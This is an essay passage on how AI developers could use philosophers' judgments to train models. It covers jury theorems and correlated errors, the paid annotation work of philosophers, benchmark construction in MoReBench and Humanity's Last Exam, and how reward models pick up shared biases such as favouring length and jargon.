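| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |

When errors have a correlation of 0.2, a hundred judges count as about five independent ones. No panel can count as more than five, however large, because the limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. The last 90 judges together add less than the second, third and fourth. The nine language-model judges mentioned earlier, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, count as 2.2 independent judges.

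The correlation ρ in the formula is between the judges' errors, not their scores. If two philosophers give similar scores because they both recognise good work, that similarity does no harm. The developer can't tell from agreement alone how much of it comes from shared errors, so they have to assume a value for ρ.

### When the shared part is wrong

Condorcet's result also implies that when independent judges are each right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. If 101 such judges are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) extended the theorem to judges of unequal ability, and there too a very large panel is almost certain to be wrong if its members' average accuracy is below one half.

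A large panel can be right less often than a single philosopher, even if philosophers are right more often than not when they think for themselves. Suppose their training suggests an answer to every question. Half the time a philosopher repeats that answer. Otherwise she thinks for herself and is right 60% of the time, whether or not the training is right. She will then be right on 80% of the questions where the training is right and 30% of those where it is wrong, so the majority of a large panel will nearly always agree with the training. If the training is right on only 40% of questions, a single philosopher will be right on half of them, but the panel will be right on only about 40%. The majority vote overrides philosophers who correctly depart from their training as well as those who do so mistakenly.

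In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked art professionals, mostly gallery managers, to estimate the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had about a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority vote did so only about 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, which is a sensible reason to guess low about an unfamiliar piece, but the vote counted this shared reason once for every voter.

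### Juries whose votes depend on each other

Philosophers' votes can be dependent even when they are cast in secret. Two philosophers who have never met may have read the same textbook, and a bad argument in it can mislead both of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls such influences common causes, and its examples include shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and a hot or noisy room. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four kinds of independence and argue that which one applies depends on how people interact and form their opinions.

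One way to restore independence is to consider only questions on which the common causes are the same. Among questions where the textbook misleads everyone, one philosopher's mistake doesn't change the probability of another's. But philosophers probably aren't better than chance on those questions, so the competence assumption fails. The encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension, because holding more common causes fixed makes independence more plausible but competence less plausible.

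Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore proved a theorem with a weaker competence assumption. Judges may do badly on some questions, but questions on which they have a 70% chance of being right must be at least as common as those on which they have a 30% chance, and the same must hold for every other pair of chances equally far above and below 50%. Larger panels are then more reliable. As the panel grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share on which they favour neither answer, so it approaches 100% only if the circumstances favour the truth on every question.

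In each row of this table, a single judge is right about 60% of the time.

| Misleading questions | Accuracy on misleading questions | Accuracy on the others | Accuracy of a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% | Nearly 100% |
| 25% | 30% | 70% | 75% |
| 55% | 40% | 84% | 45% |

The middle row satisfies Dietrich and Spiekermann's assumption. Its panel splits about 70 to 30 on every question, whether the larger side is right or wrong, so the developer can't use the size of the majority to find the misleading questions. The bottom row violates the assumption, and its panel does worse than any of its members. The judges' errors in that row have a correlation of only 0.2, the same as in the example of the five schools, where the majority was right 68% of the time. The effective number is therefore only a rough guide to how well a majority will do. *Bounds on the competence of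 a homogeneous jury* (2012) proves more generally that a large jury of moderately competent members can do worse than a coin toss if their votes are unfavourably correlated.

Other results are more encouraging. In the 1990s, Krishna Ladha studied correlated votes among interchangeable voters, meaning that swapping any two of them leaves all the probabilities the same. According to the encyclopedia, a later generalisation of his work shows that, with one further assumption, larger groups of such voters are more reliable, though never infallible. This suits a developer who knows nothing that distinguishes her judges. But Kaniovski (2008) found that enlarging a positively correlated jury can make it worse up to a certain size, and better only beyond that.

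Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors, like the members of many expert panels, all rely on the same evidence. Such a panel can't do better than the best reading of that evidence, and even that reading can be wrong. Philosophers judging whether death is bad for the person who dies are in much the same position because they mostly rely on the same published arguments. Adding more judges won't supply a decisive argument that nobody has thought of yet.

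### The case for a crowd of reviewers

Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, use Condorcet's theorem to argue that public reviews of papers posted online would identify good work more reliably than journal referees do. A journal usually relies on one to three referees, and when it rejects a paper, the next journal starts again without their reports. If academics did the same amount of reviewing but published it all, each paper would probably have more usable reviews. If reviewers are right 60% of the time, going from three reviews to five raises the majority's accuracy from 65% to 68%.

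They add two theorems of their own. The first is that the average of numerical scores varies less as the number of reviewers grows. In the second, which is about reasons, a paper is a combination of features, such as how far it generalises its results, and each reviewer misjudges the best combination in some direction. With more reviewers, these biases tend to cancel out.

Neither theorem covers errors that the whole profession shares. In the theorem about scores, a paper's quality is the score that reviewers would give it on average, so if all philosophers overrated technical vocabulary, that vocabulary would count as quality. The theorem about reasons excludes such errors by assuming that biases average to zero. Arvan and colleagues defend these assumptions by arguing that peer review makes no sense without competent reviewers who roughly share a standard of quality. That is a good reply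 to someone who trusts journals, but a developer isn't committed to trusting them and wants to know whether the shared standard is a good one.

Arvan and colleagues also consider the objection that journals choose better reviewers than a crowd would supply. If reviewers err independently, a majority of three specialists who are each right 70% of the time would be right 78% of the time, and matching them would take 15 reviewers who are each right 60% of the time. If the crowd split into five schools whose members all voted alike, no number of reviewers would be enough. Arvan and colleagues reply that there is no clear evidence that journals' referees are better than average, and they suspect that eminent referees protect their own views. In a 1982 study, researchers resubmitted twelve articles to the psychology journals that had already published them. Nine got past the editors' initial checks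 unrecognised, and the journals rejected eight of those.

In neuroscience, Zahorodnii and colleagues found no correlation between how well people's own conference abstracts scored and how closely their reviews matched the community's average scores. This is some evidence that successful authors are no better at recognising quality, but not proof, because the measure penalises reviewers who notice what most others miss.

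The low agreement between referees also weakens the case for a crowd of reviewers. Arvan and colleagues take it as a sign that journal referees may barely beat chance. If crowd reviewers are no better, and each is right 51% of the time, going from three reviewers to five would raise the majority's accuracy only from 51.5% to 51.9%.

Another objection is that reviewers who can read earlier reviews will copy them. Arvan and colleagues expect academics to contest each other's reviews instead, as the early critics of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* did. They also cite studies in which academics predicted whether experiments would replicate. Prediction markets, where people can see each other's bets, did at least as well as private surveys. Finally, they cite the philosopher David Estlund's argument that reviewers can defer a good deal to influential colleagues and still be independent in the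 sense the theorem needs, as long as they add some insight of their own.

The amount of deference matters, though. In the earlier example, philosophers who were right 60% of the time when they thought for themselves could repeat a mistaken answer up to one time in six before the majority became more likely to be wrong than right. They had picked up that answer in their training, which affects reviewers before they read anyone's review.

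A crowd is easier to manipulate than a pair of referees. As a partial solution, Arvan and colleagues propose publishing the average score from recognised specialists alongside the average from everyone, an idea taken from Rotten Tomatoes, which reports critics' and audiences' film ratings separately. A large gap could mean that an organised group had attacked the paper, or that outsiders had noticed something the specialists all missed. A developer could use the same comparison to decide which answers need a closer look, but it would not detect mistakes that specialists and outsiders share.

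### Drawing judges from different traditions

A developer can raise the effective number of judges by choosing judges whose errors are less alike. Suppose two philosophers' errors have a correlation of 0.3 if they belong to the same tradition and 0.05 if they don't. A hundred judges from one tradition are then worth 3.3 independent judges, while ten from each of ten traditions are worth 12.2.

However many traditions the developer includes, the correlation of 0.05 between them limits the panel to the equivalent of 20 independent judges. This correlation reflects errors shared across the whole profession. For example, people who dislike long chains of argument probably leave philosophy early whatever tradition they start in, so their reactions will be missing from every part of the panel. The developer could add lawyers, novelists or physicists, who are trained differently, but they may be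 worse at judging philosophy, and less competent judges can lower a panel's accuracy even if their errors are independent.

The developer also has to decide whether the judges should talk to each other. According to the encyclopedia, discussion gives each person more sources to draw on but makes the group more alike, because everyone ends up with the same sources. She can record verdicts before and after the discussion, so that she has both the independent verdicts and those informed by other judges. If members of different traditions move towards the same verdict, she can ask them which argument changed their minds.

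### Weighting schools instead of heads

Even a varied panel can have too many members from one school. Suppose 60 of 100 judges belong to one school and 10 belong to each of four others. Each school votes as a block and is right 60% of the time, independently of the other schools. If every judge has one vote, the largest school always wins, so the panel is right 60% of the time. If every school has one vote, the panel is right 68% of the time.

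Members of a real school don't all make the same errors, so larger schools should usually count for somewhat more. If members' errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each school and none between schools, the school of 60 is worth 3.2 independent judges and each school of ten is worth 2.7. The best weights for the schools' average scores are proportional to these figures, so the large school should count for about a fifth more than each of the others, even though it has six times as many members.

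This method depends on how the developer divides the judges into schools. Kantians could get twice the influence if she counted those who think moral truths exist independently of us and those who think we construct them as separate schools. She could instead group judges who tend to agree, but good judges also tend to agree, because they are often right about the same things. A school may also be large because its arguments persuaded people, and reducing its weight would then discard evidence.

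Weighting corrects for a school's size but not for its mistakes. If three of the five schools share an error, they still outvote the other two, and if all five share it, no set of weights will correct it.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

A developer can also give extra credit to an answer when judges who normally disagree both approve of it. The social network X uses a version of this idea to choose which user-written corrections to display under posts.

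Suppose a theist accepts 90% of good arguments for God's existence and 50% of bad ones, while an atheist accepts 50% of good ones and 10% of bad ones. Suppose also that half the arguments are good and that the judges' mistakes are otherwise independent. If two such theists accept an argument, it has a 76% chance of being good. If a theist and an atheist both accept it, the chance is 90%. The atheist's acceptance is stronger evidence because she was inclined to reject the argument.

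Rewarding essays that both theists and atheists rate highly can remove errors that come from taking sides about God, but it may strengthen errors that the two groups share. If both learned to admire numbered premises and careful qualifications, an essay with those features will tend to please both, and the developer will reward it more than if she had asked only one group. The method also favours cautious claims, because an essay that enrages one side and inspires the other will score badly, although some important philosophy has had that effect.

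### The surprisingly popular answer

The methods so far use only judges' own views on the question. Prelec and colleagues also ask judges to predict how others will answer, then select whichever answer is more popular than predicted.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is the state's most famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also expect most people to say yes. The average predicted share of "yes" votes is therefore higher than the actual share. The correct answer, "no", gets more votes than predicted, which makes it the "surprisingly popular" answer.

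Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. For the art professionals, it effectively lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%, which removed the bias towards low prices.

The 2009 PhilPapers metasurvey asked philosophers to guess their colleagues' views, so the rule can be tried on philosophical questions. With "other" answers excluded, philosophers predicted that 50.0% would accept the analytic-synthetic distinction, and 70.6% did. Because acceptance was 20.6 points higher than predicted, the rule selects the view that the distinction exists, which is also the majority view. On Newcomb's problem, philosophers predicted that 60.0% would favor taking both boxes, and 59.6% did,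 so the rule would overturn the majority over a 0.4-point difference that could easily be chance.

Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule works for ideal respondents, who know how the vote would split if each answer were correct. Suppose philosophers knew that about 71% of them would accept the distinction if it were real and 29% if it were not, and they thought the two possibilities equally likely. They would predict that 50% would accept it. A result of 71% would then show that the distinction is real.

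Philosophers probably don't know anything like this. They may have predicted 50% because Quine's attack on the distinction is famous and they overestimated how many colleagues it had convinced. The surprise would then show that philosophers misjudged each other, not whether Quine was right. It is also unclear how the vote would have differed if the distinction weren't real. Nobody would have learned that Harrisburg is the capital if Philadelphia were. But Quine would probably have written the same paper, and philosophers would have read the same replies, whether or not his argument was sound. If they would also have voted the same way, no method of counting the votes can reveal whether the distinction is real.

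The proof also requires that respondents start from the same background knowledge, and that whatever else each of them knows is independent of what the others know once the right answer is fixed. Students of the same teacher violate the independence condition. When a question has more than two possible answers, as with free will, several answers can be more popular than predicted, so the developer needs a more complicated version of the method that compares the predictions of people who gave different answers.

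The rule can correct a shared error if some judges recognize it and the panel as a whole expects it to be common. That may happen when specialists know about an objection that most philosophers have missed. The developer could test this on philosophical questions that have known answers, such as whether an argument with a subtle logical mistake is valid. But Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when the available evidence is misleading, the answer it best supports may be wrong. If all philosophers overrate ingenious counterexamples, and all expect their colleagues to do the same, the votes will match the predictions and the rule won't detect the error.

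## Philosophers as paid annotators

AI developers can buy philosophers' judgments from companies such as Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI, which hire experts as annotators to write, rate or correct training material. According to a press report republished by beSpacific, Mercor says around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor claims on its website to pay an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total. If these figures cover the same period, the average annotator works only about five hours a week, so most of them probably have another job or are still studying.

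There is no reliable public count of the philosophers among them. Developers also employ some philosophers directly, including half a dozen or more each at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Letra P's *La inteligencia artificial promete trabajo a filósofos*, an Argentine news report. Their job is different from annotation. Amanda Askell, for example, led the work on the latest version of the principles Anthropic uses to train Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*. In The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*, OpenAI's Sam Altman claims the company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when designing ChatGPT's rules, but it is unclear what they did or how much they agreed.

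Most of the public evidence about philosophers as annotators comes from job ads. The ads show what companies ask for, but not how annotators reach their judgments or what happens to those judgments.

### Getting hired

Mercor's job listing *Philosophy PhD* offers an "Expert Philosopher" $25 to $60 an hour. Applicants must have or be working towards a doctorate in philosophy or a related field, though Mercor will consider exceptional people with a master's degree. Two other Mercor listings, *PhD Student / Graduate* and *Social Sciences PhD Expert*, offer $40 to $45 to PhDs in subjects such as philosophy, English and linguistics, and $60 to $70 to historians and social scientists, respectively. Fortune found rates of up to $150 for finance experts.

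Applicants for the first job upload a CV, answer an AI system's interview questions about it, and fill in a form. Mercor expects this to take 20 to 30 minutes. Applicants for the second job also do a sample task. Mercor's staff review the AI interviews, according to Fortune, but how they mark interviews and sample tasks is not public.

One way to mark a sample task is to compare it with a reference answer. OpenAI did something similar when it chose annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly by how closely their rankings of answers matched its researchers' own (Ouyang et al., 2022). This method works well when applicants have to find a logical mistake, but it may just select people who share the examiner's tastes when they have to judge which of two essays is better.

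Suppose a company tests 200 philosophers on ten pairs of essays and hires those who match the examiner's preference on at least eight. Half of the applicants belong to the examiner's school of thought and match her 80% of the time, while the others match her 60% of the time. About 68 of the first group will pass but only 17 of the second, so 80% of the people hired will be from the examiner's school. They will also agree with one another more than the applicants did, which could look like a sign of quality.

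Mercor also pays up to $180 for a successful referral. Nora would probably recommend friends from her own department, some of whom may have had the same supervisor. We don't know how many philosophers join this way, but a developer who wants judges who make different errors should ask.

### Writing questions and rubrics

As an Expert Philosopher, Nora has to write unambiguous questions, each with one correct answer and nine subtly incorrect ones. She also has to supply a step-by-step solution and one to five academic references.

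Nora can't ask whether death is bad for the person who dies, because philosophers disagree about the answer. She could instead ask which premise of Epicurus's argument someone must reject if they think death is bad because it takes away good years. This would test whether a model understands the debate, but not whether it can work out who is right. The need for references also favours answers already in the literature. If Nora thought of a new reply to Epicurus, she would have trouble finding a journal article that gave it as the correct answer.

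Other jobs leave more room for judgment. In the *PhD Student / Graduate* job, annotators revise a model's answers to fit "expert expectations", compare answers of different lengths and styles, and write "gold" responses for training. A model trained to imitate Nora's gold responses may pick up her style as well as her reasoning. For its *Philosophy Prompt Generation and Annotation Specialist (English)* job, CrowdGen by Appen sought a philosophy expert to write difficult problems and rate answers for "conceptual accuracy and depth", but also wrote "No experience required" in the listing.

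Mercor's contractors sometimes write rubrics, or scoring guides, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Developers use rubrics to train and evaluate models. A rubric lets an AI judge score thousands of answers without asking a philosopher about each one. But if a philosopher writes a rubric that gives too much credit for mentioning objections, the AI judge will repeat that mistake whenever it scores an answer that mentions them.

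### Review and pay

Philosophers seem to have published very little about their own experience of this work. The closest account is circe's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, about a friend, R, who was studying mathematics and philosophy in the UK. R worked on mathematics for Outlier, Scale AI's platform. After two hours of unpaid onboarding and an hour-long webinar, he wrote problems with a single final answer and corrected the model's reasoning at the first wrong line.

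Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every problem and answer. R earned the advertised $50 an hour for writing problems but only $25 for reviewing other people's, and reviewing made up half of his tasks. If the model solved his problem quickly, he earned nothing for the time he spent on it.

In mathematics, a reviewer can check the answer by working through the proof. Suppose a company used the same system for comparisons between philosophy essays, and paid Nora $40 only if a reviewer approved her choice. She prefers essay A, but thinks there is a 70% chance the reviewer will prefer B. She would earn $12 on average by choosing A and $28 by choosing B. If she chose B, the developer would be paying for her guess about the reviewer's opinion. That guess could easily be wrong, as philosophers' guesses about their colleagues' views often were in the 2009 metasurvey.

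It is unclear whether any company pays philosophers this way, but annotators may give safe answers even without such a rule. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and loss of access to work among their problems. An annotator who doesn't know how the company evaluates her and could lose the work has reason to give the answer she thinks most reviewers expect.

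Payment per task creates a different problem, because more careful work earns less per hour. Mercor's *Philosophy Assessment Specialist* role offers $42.50 per task, which involves writing or checking multiple-choice questions. If Nora finishes one in an hour, she earns $42.50 an hour, but if she spends three hours making sure that all the wrong answers are really wrong, she earns about $14 an hour.

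### What reaches the developer

When annotators disagree, someone has to decide which answer to deliver. Suppose ten philosophers compare two pairs of essays. All ten prefer A in the first pair, but only six do in the second. If the company delivers only the majority answer, the developer receives "A" both times and can't tell that four philosophers disagreed about the second pair. It is not publicly known how often companies also supply each annotator's verdict.

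Advisor Perspectives reports that contractors sign strict non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders can't easily check any of this. R knew his projects by code names such as Green Eggs and Ham. Philosophers who noticed that a rubric misrepresented Kant, or that reviewers kept rejecting one school's arguments, might not be free to tell colleagues outside the project. They can at least discuss journal rejections in public.

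### Moral philosophers and MoReBench

The best-documented project is *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning built around 1,000 dilemmas. Chiu and colleagues, some of whom worked at Scale AI, recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy. Thirty-four had a doctorate or a law degree, and the others had a bachelor's or master's degree and relevant professional experience.

For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and weighted each from −3 to +3. A second expert could add, edit or remove criteria, and the research team then reviewed the result. This process produced 23,018 criteria.

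In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to continue to the summit for medical research even though Alex, the most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. The rubric gives three points for stating a clear conclusion and three for considering that Alex's illness could signal danger for the others. It subtracts three points for claiming that one option is universally correct.

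The second experts were told to remove criteria that relied on claims many moral philosophers reject. This helps make the test fair to different moral theories, but it also leaves out their disagreements. If a consequentialist thought the number of lives the research might save was decisive, and a Kantian thought it was irrelevant, neither view could be a criterion. Chiu and colleagues wrote separate rubrics for five moral theories, but only for 150 cases.

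Two experts independently judged whether answers from three AI models met the criteria in 100 of the rubrics. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.75, much higher than the figures for journal referees. But they were deciding whether an answer mentioned, for example, the danger to other climbers. They could agree about this and still disagree about whether the criterion belonged in the rubric or whether the answer was good. The researchers could test how far philosophers agree about what belongs in a rubric by comparing rubrics that two experts wrote separately for the same dilemma.

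Chiu and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics favoured one conclusion. Experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas, and the two sets had almost the same average score (0.53 and 0.55). The rubrics also distinguished low-, medium- and high-quality arguments. This was a fairly easy test, because the experts had written the low-quality arguments in the style of an average middle-school pupil and the medium ones in the style of a college student. The result doesn't show that the rubrics can distinguish competent from excellent philosophy.

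Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44% of the rubrics broke the project's own rule that criteria should apply to most good answers, not just to one line of argument. When they rewrote these rubrics, the models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points. A system trained on the original rubrics could therefore have lost points for reasoning well in a way the expert hadn't thought of.

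Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write their own rubrics. Those by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the experts' rubrics. But LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81%, so this may show only that the considerations in a dilemma are easy to list. Philosophers' judgments are probably more valuable for deciding how much each consideration matters, and two rubrics can include nearly all the same considerations but give them different weights.

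### Philosophy in Humanity's Last Exam

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) paid contributors from a prize fund instead of by the hour. They collected 2,500 difficult questions from nearly 1,000 contributors and paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors could also become co-authors. Outlier's *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance* recruited people to write questions for the same project.

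Philosophy is among the 50 most common subjects in the exam, though the subject list doesn't give the number of questions. Phan and colleagues told reviewers to score any question about what is ethical or unethical zero. For other philosophy questions, reviewers usually checked whether the explanation referred to a book, a paper or a standard theory. Such a reference can show that Kant held a view, but not that the view is correct.

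Contributors first had to test their questions on leading AI models, and could generally submit only those the models got wrong. This filter raises the share of questions with mistaken reference answers. Suppose philosophers write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong reference answer, and the models answer 80% of all the questions correctly. The models will fail 190 of the other 950. They will also be marked wrong on nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, because a correct answer won't match the reference. About 240 questions will then pass the filter, and about 20% of them will be faulty, up from 5% of the original set.

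Human reviewers can remove some of these, but Phan and colleagues didn't expect them to check an explanation fully if it would take more than five minutes. In a later audit of 200 questions, experts disagreed with the reference answer in an estimated 15.4% of cases, even after the contributors had a chance to reply. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam had incorrect or physically impossible answers. Physicists can find such mistakes by redoing the calculation, but a mistake about what follows from Kant's theory could be harder to find, especially if the reviewer had learned the same interpretation.

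### Agreement in other fields

Agreement figures from commercial philosophy projects are not public, so a developer has to compare the published projects with work in other fields.

| What the judges decided | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better (InstructGPT, 2022) | Contractors | 73% |
| Whether a reference answer is right (Humanity's Last Exam) | Experts in many subjects | About 85% |
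| The same, for biology, chemistry and health | Experts in those subjects | About 82% |
| Whether an answer meets a criterion (MoReBench) | Experts in moral philosophy | Kappa of 0.75 |
| Whether a counterexample works (Drucker and Mahowald) | Philosophers and a linguist | Kappa of 0.27 |

If chance agreement is 50%, the InstructGPT figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. Those annotators compared answers to everyday requests, so philosophers comparing essays on free will might well agree less. A second group of InstructGPT annotators, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77% of the time. So screening for agreement with the researchers didn't visibly make annotators agree more with each other, though it might in philosophy, where schools differ more systematically.

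The figures also depend on how a project treats dissent. Phan and colleagues report that disagreement about the biology, chemistry and health questions would rise from 18% to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer were enough to flag a question. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence for the answer that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. Discussing a philosophy question could bring out similar facts about what someone wrote, but would be less likely to settle whether they were right.

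### Who the annotators are likely to be

The advertisements suggest that many of the available philosophers are doctoral students or recent graduates. *Philosophy Expert*, listed on the jobs site of the investment firm Base10, is for doctoral students and graduates who have published at least one article. Most contributors work 5 to 20 hours a week. Pay of $25 to $60 an hour is probably more attractive to them than to a professor with a secure salary. Some senior philosophers may work as reviewers instead. Mercor's *Expert Reviewer (PhD Degree or Professors Preferred)* offers $50 to $70, though it isn't specific to philosophy. If professors review students' work, the students have another reason to guess what the professors would approve.

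The reviewer job and Scale AI's *PhD Data Partner, Contract* are open only to people in the United States. *PhD Student / Graduate* excludes people on two visas that many foreign graduates in the United States rely on. But Mercor's *Assistant Professor of Philosophy*, a repost of the Expert Philosopher job, is listed as open worldwide, and Letra P describes openings in Argentina for remote freelance evaluators.

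Of the 53 MoReBench experts, 29 were from the United States, nine from the United Kingdom and six from Canada. Two were from India, one from Mexico, one from Korea, and none from Africa or China. About three quarters were men.

The annotators' philosophical traditions are harder to establish. Mercor asks Expert Philosophers to know "canonical texts across traditions", and in another advertisement it asks for a religion and philosophy expert to make revisions that improve "cultural authenticity". But the work is mostly in English, so most of the annotators are probably analytic philosophers, as most respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers survey were. Chiu and colleagues published their experts' degrees, ages, sexes and countries, but not where they studied, who supervised them or which tradition they belonged to. A developer could ask the company to attach this information to each verdict without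 naming anyone.

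## What a reward model learns from philosophers' preferences

Suppose an annotation company gives a developer 10,000 verdicts, each recording which of two essays a philosopher preferred. The developer now has to use them to train a reward model that can score essays no philosopher has read.

### From verdicts to scores

The standard method uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each essay a score, r, and the probability that a judge prefers essay A to essay B is

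1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

This is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B). The probability is 50% if the two essays have the same score, 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and 80% if it is higher by 1.39. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the probability.

The scores mean very little at first. For each verdict, the training procedure uses the formula to calculate the probability of the philosopher's choice, then adjusts the model slightly to raise it. Less probable choices cause larger adjustments. If the formula gives A an 80% chance, a vote for B changes the scores four times as much as a vote for A. The adjustments therefore cancel out when A gets four votes for every vote for B, or 80% of the total.

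The model computes each score from the essay's text, so it learns to rely on features that many of the preferred essays share. This lets it score new essays, but it also means that the judges' shared habits can affect the scores.

### Why random mistakes do limited harm

Suppose 80% of philosophers would choose A if they read carefully, but a share e of the verdicts is reversed at random because people are tired or click the wrong button. The data will then show a preference for A of

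e + (1 − 2e) × 0.8.

| Share of verdicts reversed | Recorded preference for A | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

A stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the verdicts are reversed. Reversals shrink the difference in score, but more data makes up for the lost precision. With 30% reversed, the developer would need about nine times as many verdicts to estimate the original 80% equally well. If she knows the error rate, she can also correct the shrinkage with a method that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. The guide puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%, though *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) says they may exceed 20%.

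Experiments with real reward models mostly fit this account. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on everyday conversations after reversing up to 50% of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The typical difference in score halved when about 16% of the small model's labels were reversed, compared with about 33% for a larger model. In the example above, the difference would halve at 22%.

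Wu also found two reasons for caution. As the errors increased, the scores depended more on length, and the correlation between the two rose from 0.16 to 0.39. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs closest in score, the small model changed its preference on 40% of pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random (44%). Reversing the 30% furthest apart changed 23%. A group of tired philosophers would not get every close pair wrong, but people probably do make more mistakes when pairs are close, as two competent essays on free will could easily be. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) assumes this higher error rate in its simulations.

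A developer might try to find and correct the mistaken verdicts. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proposes a method that estimates how far to trust each verdict during training. In tests on a language model with 10% to 30% of labels reversed, performance did not fall as that share increased.

But the method gives full weight to every verdict that fits the pattern it has found so far, and reduces the weight of a verdict, or reverses it, only when it clearly contradicts that pattern. If most philosophers overrate technical vocabulary, the method could treat the verdicts of the few who prefer a plainer essay as mistakes. Luo and colleagues' mathematical guarantee assumes that the first version of the model points in the right direction, and a shared error would prevent that.

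### Why shared preferences are different

Suppose philosophers choose a technical essay over an equally good plain one 60% of the time. The fitted reward model will give technical vocabulary a bonus of about 0.41. With 100 such comparisons, the 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the developer can't be sure that the preference exists. With 10,000, the margin is about one point, so the developer can be more confident that the preference exists, but the model still rewards technical vocabulary.

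Correcting for random errors doesn't remove a preference for technical essays either. If philosophers prefer the technical essay 60% of the time and 30% of their verdicts are randomly reversed, the recorded preference falls to 54%, and the correction restores it to 60%.

The reward model can also turn a mild preference into a strict rule. Philosophers in this example choose the plain essay 40% of the time, but the reward model gives the technical one a higher score every time. The technical essay would score higher even if the plain one had a slightly better argument. An argument good enough to win 55% of comparisons between equally plain essays adds only 0.20 to the score, about half the bonus for technical vocabulary.

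The size of the bonus depends on which philosophers the developer hires. Suppose one group chooses the technical essay 60% of the time and a second group chooses it 40% of the time. If the two groups supply equal numbers of verdicts, their preferences cancel out and the bonus disappears. If the first group supplies 80% of the verdicts, the panel chooses the technical essay 56% of the time, and most of the bonus remains.

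A reward model can even give higher scores for a feature that no judge cares about. For example, nearly all the long criticisms that Cooper and colleagues wrote are strong, so a model trained on their ratings could learn to overrate long, weak ones.

### Which features philosophers might reward

The best evidence concerns length. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) used a randomized trial to test whether researchers overrate long reviews of scientific papers. It took ten reviews from the machine learning conference NeurIPS and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755, for example by repeating the headings as introductory sentences or pasting in the abstract of the paper under review. Each of 458 reviewers and senior reviewers then rated either the original or the padded version of one review.

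The padded versions scored an average of 4.29 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the originals. If we pick one rating of each version at random, the padded version wins 64% of the time, counting ties as half. In the formula above, that would make the padding worth 0.58. Padding most improved ratings of whether the review covered everything it should, but evaluators also thought the padded reviews showed a better understanding of the paper.

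The trial shows that experts can mistake length for quality even in their own field. Nobody in the trial saw both versions side by side, and philosophers who did might be less easily fooled. They also read essays for different reasons than they read reviews. But two AI-written essays on the same question are rarely copies of each other, so padding in one may be hard to spot.

The evidence on technical vocabulary comes from everyday questions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote ordinary answers, such as one about the benefits of exercise, with more jargon but roughly the same content. When comparing each original with its rewrite, reward models disagreed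 with the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs, mostly because the models preferred jargon more often than people did. Philosophers might also reward unnecessary technical terms, but this is a conjecture. In philosophy, technical terms often make an argument more precise, so a preference for them could be partly justified.

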